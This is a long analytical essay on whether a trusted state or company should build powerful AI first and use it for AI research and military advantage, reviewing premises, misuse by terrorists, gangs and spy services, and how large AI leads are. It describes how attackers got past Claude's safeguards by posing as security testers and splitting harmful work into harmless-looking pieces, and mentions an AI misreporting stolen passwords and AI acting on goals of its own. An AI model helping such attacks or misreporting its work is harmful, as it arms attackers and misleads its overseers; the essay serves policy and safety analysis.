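# Misuse of powerful AI by those who hold it, and the case for using it first in AI research and the military

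## The argument for going first, and the terms needed to judge it

Powerful AI means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work and can act on its own for long periods. A company or state that controlled it could design weapons, break into foreign computer networks or monitor a whole population with far fewer human helpers than this takes today. Some people conclude that a state or company they trust should build it first and use it for AI research and military strength before anyone else can. The head of a leading AI company, a congressional commission and the White House have each made some version of this argument since 2024, and critics have responded.

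Much of the literature uses the term *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets a high bar for it, defining an AGI as at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Distinguishing these levels matters because a correct claim about what superintelligence would do for an army may be false of the first powerful AI.

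### Holding a powerful AI, and misusing it

The holder of a powerful AI is the person, company or state that decides what the AI does. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough computers can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers is a holder. A government that can give the company orders is also a holder, perhaps the more important one. A spy service that copies the file becomes a holder too, and the company cannot take the copy back. Customers who rent access have less control, since the company can refuse their requests or close their accounts.

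Misuse is serious harm that a human intends and the AI helps to carry out. Suppose a city loses its electricity for a month. If a general ordered an AI to break into the control systems and shut them down, that is misuse. If the AI shut them down against its holder's wishes to pursue a goal of its own, that is loss of control. If an engineer asked for a routine test and the AI mistakenly ran it on the live network, that is an accident, because neither of them intended a blackout. The harm to the city is the same in all three cases, but the remedies are largely different.

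The difference matters most for *alignment*, the degree to which an AI does what its developer or user intends. Better alignment makes loss of control less likely, but it does not protect against the general and may help him, because a perfectly obedient AI also obeys bad orders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore list takeover by misaligned AI and catastrophic misuse of *aligned* AI as separate risks, which rest on different assumptions.

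### Four terms from the debate

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough, in the words of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, "to achieve complete world domination". Most military advantages fall far short of this, since a country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere. A state whose AI could switch off every rival's missiles, radar and command networks at once would have a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this idea gives an AI race a finishing line. Nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product, because no level of it ends the contest and a country that is behind this year may catch up later.

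An *intelligence explosion* is rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress that happens because AI does the AI research. Researchers build a model that is good at AI research, it helps build a better model, and the better model does the next round of research faster.

A leader's *calendar lead* is the time its nearest rival needs to reach the leader's present capability. The *capability gap* is how much better the leader's AI is than the rival's on the same day. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and AI capability, measured by some score, doubles every four months. The leader's AI then scores twice as high as the rival's. If AI takes over the research on both sides, the score might double every month instead. Once both have moved to that faster pace, a four-month lead is worth four doublings, so the leader's AI scores sixteen times as high, even though the rival is still only four months behind.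 These numbers are invented, but the mechanism they illustrate is why people who expect an intelligence explosion care so much about short leads.

A *first-mover advantage* is a benefit that goes to whoever acts first and that latecomers cannot fully recover. It can be modest, bringing money and influence but nothing close to world domination. For example, if one country's companies supply most of the world's AI, foreign firms will build their products around those companies' technical standards, and a later competitor will have to adopt those standards or persuade everyone to switch.

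The last term, *security dilemma*, comes from international relations. It describes a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose a state builds a missile shield purely for protection. Its neighbour sees that its own missiles may no longer deter an attack and builds more, so the first state faces a larger arsenal than before. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the mere possibility that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world may set off an intense security dilemma. In the worst case, a rival launches a *preventive attack* to stop the leading state from gaining a future advantage.

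### Who has made the argument

The oldest version of the argument for going first appeals to the benefit to mankind as a whole, not to rivalry between states. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; often dated to 1965) with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

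In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered several projects competing to build the same machine, and asked whether the front-runner could turn its lead into a decisive strategic advantage. He argued for collaboration rather than a race, but his term gave later writers a name for what the winner of a race would gain.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the analysis into advice for the United States in *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technology was against Iraq in the Gulf War. He thought a lead of only months might be enough if an intelligence explosion were fast enough. He expected China to compete seriously by building more power stations and data centres and by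 stealing algorithms or model weights from American laboratories.

Aschenbrenner wanted a long lead for safety as well as for military reasons. He imagined the United States delaying by six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure that it could trust its AI, or diverting much of its computing power to alignment research. He thought this possible with a two-year lead, but said a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". The leader in the running example is four months ahead, so a six-month delay would use up more than its whole lead. In the last step of Aschenbrenner's plan, once it is clear that the United States will win, it offers China and others non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and in return they accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

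Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed something similar in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of the benefits to any country that supported its strategy (the "carrot"), until even its adversaries did better by joining than by competing. Amodei wanted a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", and hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The physicist Max Tegmark quoted the passage at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) and called the plan a suicide race, because he expected both sides to build AGI before anyone knew how to control it.

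Amodei has since put more weight on the conditions. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a sequel about the risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wrote it to jar people into a public debate. City AM's *How seriously should we take Anthropic founder's 'civilisational threat' essay?* quotes him as still wanting to "arm democracies with AI", but "carefully and within limits". He also listed AI companies among the dangers and said their governance deserved a lot of scrutiny.

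By then the argument had reached official documents. The *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that Congress set up to monitor the security side of trade with China, listed AGI first among its recommendations on 19 November 2024. All twelve members backed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. They asked Congress to give the government authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the defence secretary put a "DX" priority rating on the supplies that the project would need. The commissioners defined AGI loosely, as systems that are "as good as or better than" humans and that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition does not separate powerful AI from superintelligence, so it is somewhat unclear what the programme would be racing towards.

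The Trump administration followed on 23 July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens with a race for "global dominance" that the United States and its allies must win. Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts, in the race against China* (2025) reported that the plan also aimed to speed up military adoption of AI. The plan's opening claim is weaker than Aschenbrenner's. Officials wrote that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits", but a country could win these first-mover advantages without coming near a decisive strategic advantage. On the government's *AI Action Plan* web page, the same sentence reads "economic and security benefits". The two phrases are not equivalent, because a state can add to its military strength without becoming safer. Rendall and colleagues record that President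 Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

### The seven premises

None of these people sets the whole argument out step by step. Put together from their versions, it needs seven premises.

1. Others would misuse powerful AI. If the trusted leader holds back, some state, company or group that gets there later will use the technology for conquest, repression or mass killing.
2. The leader has a lead it can keep. Rivals will not quickly close the distance by copying published methods, stealing weights or building more data centres.
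3. Using the AI for AI research widens the lead. The capability gap grows, and the leader gains enough from this to justify the computing power and the risk.
4. Military use turns the lead into security. Better AI becomes better weapons and defences in time to matter, and these make the leader safer as well as stronger.
5. Rivals' responses do not cancel the gain. Other states may speed up their own programmes, sabotage the leader's data centres or attack, and the leader still comes out ahead.
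6. The leader itself can be trusted or checked. Neither the company nor the government will misuse the AI, and no small group inside them will use it to take political control without lawful authority.
7. No alternative does better. Agreements between states, deterrence, or a slower and more defensive programme would each leave the world, or at least the leader, worse off.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case more briefly, with four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and somebody else is racing or probably will. They ask only whether racing serves the racing nation's own interest. A government that has no doubts about itself might consider the sixth premise optional for answering that question. Allies, neutral countries and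 citizens of the leading state need the premise, because they need some reason to expect that this particular winner will treat them well.

The argument also assumes that the AI stays under its holder's control, which is not one of the seven listed premises. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes two camps that expect much the same pace of progress but disagree about this assumption. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" think the first state to build superintelligence will control it and overpower the others, while believers in the "extinction doctrine" think nobody will control it. If the second camp is right, the seven premises hardly matter, because the state that wins the race won't be able to use what it built.

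The full conclusion needs all seven premises, but part of the argument can survive if one fails. If the third is false, a leader might still gain something by giving its present AI to its armed forces. If the first is false, the argument loses most of its urgency. A reader who thought each premise 90 per cent likely, and independent of the others, would have to put the chance that all seven are true at a little under one half (0.9 to the seventh power is about 0.48). The premises are not really independent, so this figure is only a rough warning against accepting an argument because each step sounds plausible.

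### Why AI research usually comes before military use

The third premise comes before the fourth because, in the dominance doctrine as Amadori and colleagues describe it, AI research makes the lead self-reinforcing, and military technology then converts it into power over others. Unlike a better weapon, a better AI researcher produces better AI, which can then work on weapons, defences, code-breaking or anything else. If a leader devoted its four months entirely to military uses, its armed forces would be working with today's weaker AI, and a rival that spent the same months on AI research might overtake it.

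Much AI research consists of writing code and running experiments in data centres that the holder already has, so results can come back in days or weeks. New weapons take longer because they have to be procured, produced and tested, and soldiers then have to learn to use them. A military build-up is also harder to hide than a change in what a data centre is computing, so a leader that fears a preventive attack has reason to delay the build-up.

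The order is not fixed. Aschenbrenner thought that the first superintelligent systems might be enough by themselves, for instance by hacking an opponent's forces to shut them down. In that case, the research and the weapon would be nearly the same thing. He also expected states that were falling behind to have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres before the gap became permanent. A leader that took this threat seriously would need some of its AI working on defence from the start.

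## Working out who else could misuse a powerful AI

According to the first premise, if the trusted leader waits, someone else will use powerful AI for conquest, repression or mass killing. That could be an embittered loner, an extortion gang or a foreign spy service. These actors want different things and would get hold of an AI in different ways, so a measure that stops one of them may not stop the others.

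The harms also differ. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, sorts the catastrophes that could follow from human decisions about AI into four groups. *War* covers conflicts that AI causes or worsens. *Totalitarianism* covers cases where AI helps a bad value system gain absolute control over most of humanity. *Decay* covers societies that become too fragile to survive, for instance because very destructive weapons have become cheap. *Non-anthropocentric disasters* are futures that look tolerable to people but are much worse than they could have been, for example because animals go on suffering.

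To test the premise, it is useful to distinguish misuse that kills many people from misuse that entrenches tyranny. A small group with the right weapon might be able to kill many people, but entrenching tyranny requires governing for years, which in practice takes a state or something close to one.

Martin rates war as high in severity and moderate in plausibility, and totalitarianism as moderate to high in severity but low in plausibility. He thinks decay is likely but, except for the spread of dangerous weapons, less severe. These ratings rest on what he calls "initial intuition and judgement", so they are useful mainly for deciding what to look at first. He puts biological weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the near-term list because software can do much of the work, the damage could be great and the barriers are falling. Most of the evidence since then concerns those two.

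### Four questions about a possible misuser

1. What do they want? Money, secrets, publicity and mass death call for different capabilities, and most people who would misuse an AI for the first three have no interest in the fourth.
2. How would they get access? They could open an ordinary account, download an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may copy and run), steal the weights of a better model, or build their own.
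3. What does the AI add to what they could already do?
4. What still stands in their way? They may lack materials, equipment, practical skill or helpers who keep quiet, and the police may find them first.

The answer to the third question depends on what the model is compared with. Researchers usually compare people who have an AI with people who have only a search engine. A developer can also compare its model with rival models already on the market, which tends to make the added risk look small. If five companies each sell a model that could help a poisoner, each can truthfully report that its own model adds almost nothing, yet the poisoner has help that he lacked before any of them existed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 assessment, Zvi credits the company with covering both absolute and marginal risk but finds it odd that it left cyberattacks out of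 its core threats.

### A lone attacker and a criminal group

A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how much one person can now do with AI. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used the company's Claude models against European political parties, media and think-tanks. The activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, codes that let a program use a model and bill the key's owner. Claude helped write and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in common website software, and the attack worked on at least four sites. The activist's AI agents also copied about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including some that contained people's political opinions. The activist met few obstacles until Anthropic intervened.

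Criminal groups were stealing data for money long before they had AI. Anthropic also disrupted several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider, then took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In another case, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. The operators often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI. They also stole AI keys from their victims and used one of these keys to run attacks for about three weeks.

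Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it sees only what happens on its own service. It has also studied a broader sample, the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, though that sample includes only people who got caught. Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk from low-risk users, and that orchestration, the ability to link AI agents and tools into one continuing operation, now does.

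There is good evidence that individuals and gangs misuse AI, but the documented misuse does not come close to mass killing. The attackers' motives partly protect the public, since an extortionist needs victims who are alive and able to pay. That is only partly reassuring, because someone who wanted to shut down a hospital would need many of the same skills.

### A terrorist group

A few groups want mass death. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) begins its discussion of malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800. The cult hoped to bring about the end of the world. It had plenty of money, but its attempts at biological weapons failed because its members did not know enough about what they were handling.

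Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI will supply the missing knowledge. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic rises in proportion to that number. If AI assistants multiplied the number by a hundred, the risk would grow a hundredfold. This assumes that AI can give novices the required skills and that these newcomers would be as likely to attack as today's experts.

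Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested the second assumption with a laboratory experiment (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, including videos, but no AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers) turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only instruction was safety training and a short course in using AI.

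The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at one task, growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group got that far. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slightly lower chance of success) to 2.62.

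This is weak evidence of safety. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out some obstacles a terrorist would face, such as finding premises and buying materials without attracting attention, and then joining the separate steps into one project. But a determined group would have more than the trial's eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

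Tests done on a computer have had much more alarming results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

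Both studies used models from about the same period, so newer AI cannot explain why one found a fourfold gain and the other almost none. The results probably differ because laboratory work takes more than written answers. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because it helps to watch someone's hands. Treating the fourfold gain on written problems as a fourfold gain in the ability to make a weapon would badly overestimate how much those models could help a novice.

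The opposite mistake is to assume that results from mid-2025 models hold for those of late 2026. By October 2026 nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models, which leaves the developers' own judgements. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a *known* chemical or biological weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of *novel* ones. In the system card, or safety document, released with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, a view it held "with some uncertainty". Anthropic also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model.

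The second finding is less reassuring than it sounds. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic concedes that its models may already give such actors significant help, so they might have crossed the old threshold. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 decision, points out that it depends heavily on evaluations that people have to run by hand. These take time and money, so outsiders cannot easily repeat them.

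AI may do more for groups that already have some engineering expertise. Anthropic found a weapons cell in northern Yemen that was using Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code for rockets and missiles. The cell assigned different roles to several copies of the model and hid the purpose of the work by splitting it across sessions. Safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours its members asked Claude why. Because the cell already had the hardware and some of the expertise, it needed help with far fewer things than novices in a laboratory would.

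### A hostile state's intelligence service

A spy service has money, specialists and legal protection at home, and it can use all four routes to a powerful AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group it named GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

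The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. They also broke the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. Humans picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it. Claude did the rest, which Anthropic estimates at 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval.

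The percentage measures only the labour saved. A well-resourced state group could probably have breached some of the same targets with human hackers. The AI was also unreliable. It claimed to have working passwords when it did not and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

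Less than a year later, the company described a Russian-speaking operation, apparently working for the Russian state, that had automated more of the cycle. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, most connected with Ukraine or European defence, and also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body.

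There is also some evidence of AI being used for repression. Engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police used DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service, for a tool that compares a person's movements with police records. Anthropic says it knows this because DeepSeek had been secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude. The police could already do this kind of surveillance, but more slowly and with more staff.

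In biology, the hardest thing to determine is the users' intent. Anthropic published five cases in which scientists used Claude for research on dangerous viruses or toxins, several of them with state backing. The users hid their locations, and one platform that served such researchers used a more permissive competitor for requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind that platform, its operator returned within days. This looks suspicious, but the same research could lead to vaccines or painkillers, and people in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service have an ordinary reason to hide their location. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity from institutions tied to adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts and considered most of them ordinary civilian science.

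The scientists' good faith would not settle the matter either. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Assessors who trust the stated purpose will miss a programme that hides its aims even from its own staff, but if they assume the worst, they will treat medical research as a weapons programme.

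### Whether wide access arms attackers or defenders

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that wide access is dangerous because a single user can be enough to cause great harm. Suppose that a million people can use a model that would help with a mass killing, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting it in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is about 63 per cent. If only ten thousand people have access, it falls to about 1 per cent. These numbers are invented and an attempt may fail, but even a very low rate of bad intent matters when access is wide. A reckless user can be as harmful as a malicious one. If one research team releases a biological model for anyone to download, more cautious teams cannot undo the release.

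Anthropic addressed the same objection in its report on GTG-1002, where it asked why it should keep releasing such models. It answered that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial for cyber defence, and that its investigators had used Claude heavily to analyse data from the campaign. Anthropic sells the model, so it has an obvious interest in saying this, but the argument has some merit. Defenders can search their own software for flaws before anyone else does, and one repair protects everybody who installs it.

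The reply depends on how fast defenders can act. Many organisations install security fixes late, and Anthropic's account of the Russian operation describes AI shifting the burden back onto defenders, because attackers can rewrite their tools faster than security firms learn to recognise them. Defenders are slower still in biology. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected about one in four Americans and one in two Europeans within 100 days of its detection. An AI might design a vaccine in that time, but factories would still have to make it and clinics give it to people. The case for wide access is therefore considerably stronger for cyber tools than for the most dangerous biological knowledge.

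Restricting access also has drawbacks. A filter cannot reliably distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher who asks the same question, so Anthropic now favours trusted-user programmes for advanced biology, in which access depends on the user's identity and institution as well as the question. Whoever runs such a programme decides which scientists get the best tools. Martin worries about a larger version of this problem, in which a government sets up surveillance that it really does need to stop rogue users of AI from committing mass killings, then keeps extending it for other purposes until it becomes an instrument of tyranny.

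### What this means for going first

Suppose the leader in the running example, which is four months ahead, trains the first model that can coach a novice through making a biological weapon. Terrorists could not build such a model themselves, so they would need an account with the leader, a stolen copy of the weights, or an open-weight model of similar ability when one appears. Training the model sooner would block none of these routes, and the weights could be stolen sooner. Vetting customers, guarding the weights and screening orders for synthetic DNA would all make an attack harder, and the leader could do its share of this without speeding up.

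Supporters of going first can reply that a careful company should be ahead because a careless rival will eventually release an equivalent model. But the rival can do that whether it comes first or second. The leader's four months help only if it uses them to prepare defences or to stop the rival. Preparing defences justifies a lead used for that purpose. Stopping the rival means coercing another company or state, which needs a much stronger justification than the danger from terrorists.

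Vetting and security can keep a hostile state away from the leader's model, but they can't stop it from building its own, and in the running example it will have an equally good one in four months. The first premise gives the most support to going first in this case. But the cases up to September 2026 show states using AI to spy, steal, design weapons and watch people, all of which they did before they had AI. They do not show that a state with a much better AI would attempt conquest, or that it would refrain because someone else had built one first.

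## Measuring how far ahead the leader is

The second premise is that the leader has a lead it can keep. Rivals will eventually be able to do whatever the leader can do today, so the premise depends on how long they take. The leader also needs to know how much better its AI will be in the meantime.

### Three ways to measure a lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

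METR, another research organisation, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The result is easier to picture than an index score, but it is based mostly on software tasks.

Analysts also compare computing power, which is a poor guide to how good a model will be. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI used nearly eight times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. But computing power also determines how many copies of a model its holder can run. If two holders have equally good models and one has ten times as many chips, that holder can run about ten times as many copies, an advantage that tests of a single copy don't measure.

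### The running example in numbers

At 14 index points a year, the four-month lead in the running example is a capability gap of about 4.7 points (14 × 4/12). For comparison, GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 5 points more in December 2025 than GPT-5 had four months earlier. At the older pace of 6 points a year, the same lead would have been a gap of 2 points.

If task length doubles every four months, a leader who is four months ahead has AI that can handle tasks twice as long as the rival's AI can. When the rival's AI can finish a job that takes a skilled person one day, the leader's can finish a two-day job. A software company would pay a lot for that advantage. It is much less clear that the advantage would let one state overpower another, since the rival's staff could often split the two-day job in half and check the work in between. The gap might grow much larger if AI took over AI research,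 which the third premise covers.

### How far behind the rivals are

The gap between open and closed models differs somewhat from the gap between China and the United States, though people often treat them as the same because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Alibaba, for instance, sells access to Qwen 3.6 Plus without publishing the weights, and OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

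Epoch AI has estimated both gaps, and its newest figures appear in *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers hacking ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering.

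| Source | Comparison | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese behind American models, general index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind closed models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | A Chinese model behind leading American ones, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
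| AISI | Open-weight behind closed models, cyber tasks | Models up to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight behind closed models, cyber tasks | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

None of the averages comes near the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive. Rivals reach each new level of capability within months, but the leader has advanced further by then, so the lag has not disappeared. Epoch's earlier average for open-weight models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, slightly less than the figure for 2026.

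How far this supports the second premise depends on what the leader wants the lead for. The leader might have better AI than its rivals for years, but if it needs them to lack a particular capability, such as the ability to design a new kind of weapon, it has only a few months before they have it too.

A company's lead is usually shorter than its country's. After OpenAI released GPT-5, Google took a little over three months to beat the model's score on Epoch AI's index. The first Chinese model to beat it, GLM-5.1, came after eight months. Someone who wants a trusted company to go first therefore can't rely on the American lead over China, because that company's nearest rival is probably another American company. A government that can give orders to both companies has the longer lead.

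### Why the measurements disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how catching up is defined. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. An open-weight model counted as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs. This is a low bar, and when Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher actual score, the average lag grew from four months to six. The average capability gap was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year and more than the 4.7 points in the running example.

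The measured lag also depends on the index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Applying the same rule to Epoch's scores gives a lag of about seven months for GLM-5.2.

Models also come out in jumps, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, so a rival's score usually falls between those of two earlier leaders. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3 on Epoch's index. The earlier leader that scored just above it was a little over four months old, and the one just below it was more than five months old. Finding the date when Epoch's trend line reached 157.3, the method closest to the one scaling01 prefers, also gives a lag of about five months.

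Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, by contrast, called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). But a small percentage gap in scores can correspond to a long lag in time. Kimi K3, for example, scored only about 3 per cent below the leader on Epoch's index. The percentage means little because the zero point of such an index is arbitrary.

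Tests also stop distinguishing between models once they become too easy. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved some hacking tasks every time, so AISI could compare them on those tasks only by price. GLM-5.2, the follower, was cheaper, at $6.12 a task against $15.17. Developers can also tune their models to public tests. Epoch thinks open-weight developers do this more, since their models tend to do worse on private tests. Two of CAISI's nine tests were private, which may partly explain why its eight-month estimate is so long.

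A general index can also hide a weakness in a particular field. AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks, but only an almost seven-month-old one on the simulated attack. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also warned that open-weight models might not soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3 apparently did not repeat it, as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed "significantly below" the newest leading models.

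A model that trails the leader can still be dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. The existence of a better model makes little difference to someone who wants to attack browsers that haven't been updated.

Models that companies use internally but have not released are the hardest to measure, because public rankings omit them. Suppose the leader tests its best model for three months before release, while its rival releases immediately. If public rankings show a four-month lead, the real lead is seven months. If instead the rival waits three months and the leader releases immediately, the real lead is one month, and the leader may not know it.

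Mistakes of this kind have driven arms races before. According to a 2026 *Foreign Policy* article, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval reported on in Russian, the US Air Force expected in 1957 that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960. By the time the forecast proved wrong, the United States had sped up its own missile programme.

### What erodes a lead

Catching up with the leader takes less computing power than leading. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and Kimi K2.5 came within two index points of GPT-5 less than six months later. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and the figures don't show how Moonshot did it. But a follower has several kinds of help that the first company lacked.

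Published research is the simplest way for rivals to learn what the leader knows. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also study how it is built. Even an announcement helps, because a rival that knows something is possible can spend its money more confidently. Employees who change companies take their knowledge with them, including which experiments failed, something companies rarely publish. California, where several of the leading laboratories are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. This probably shortens one American company's lead over another more than it shortens the American lead over China.

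*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The follower sends the leader's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It can do this without the weights, using one account, or thousands if the leader is watching for unusual use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. A follower can't start distilling a model until the leader gives customers access to it, and will struggle to overtake that model if it only copies answers.

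Stealing the weights is worse for the leader because the thief gets the whole model at once. If a spy service copied the leader's newest model on the day training finished, the four-month lead would fall to zero. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and without the methods and staff that produced it, might fall behind again when the leader finished the next one. But if the stolen model were good at AI research, the thief could use it to develop a successor.

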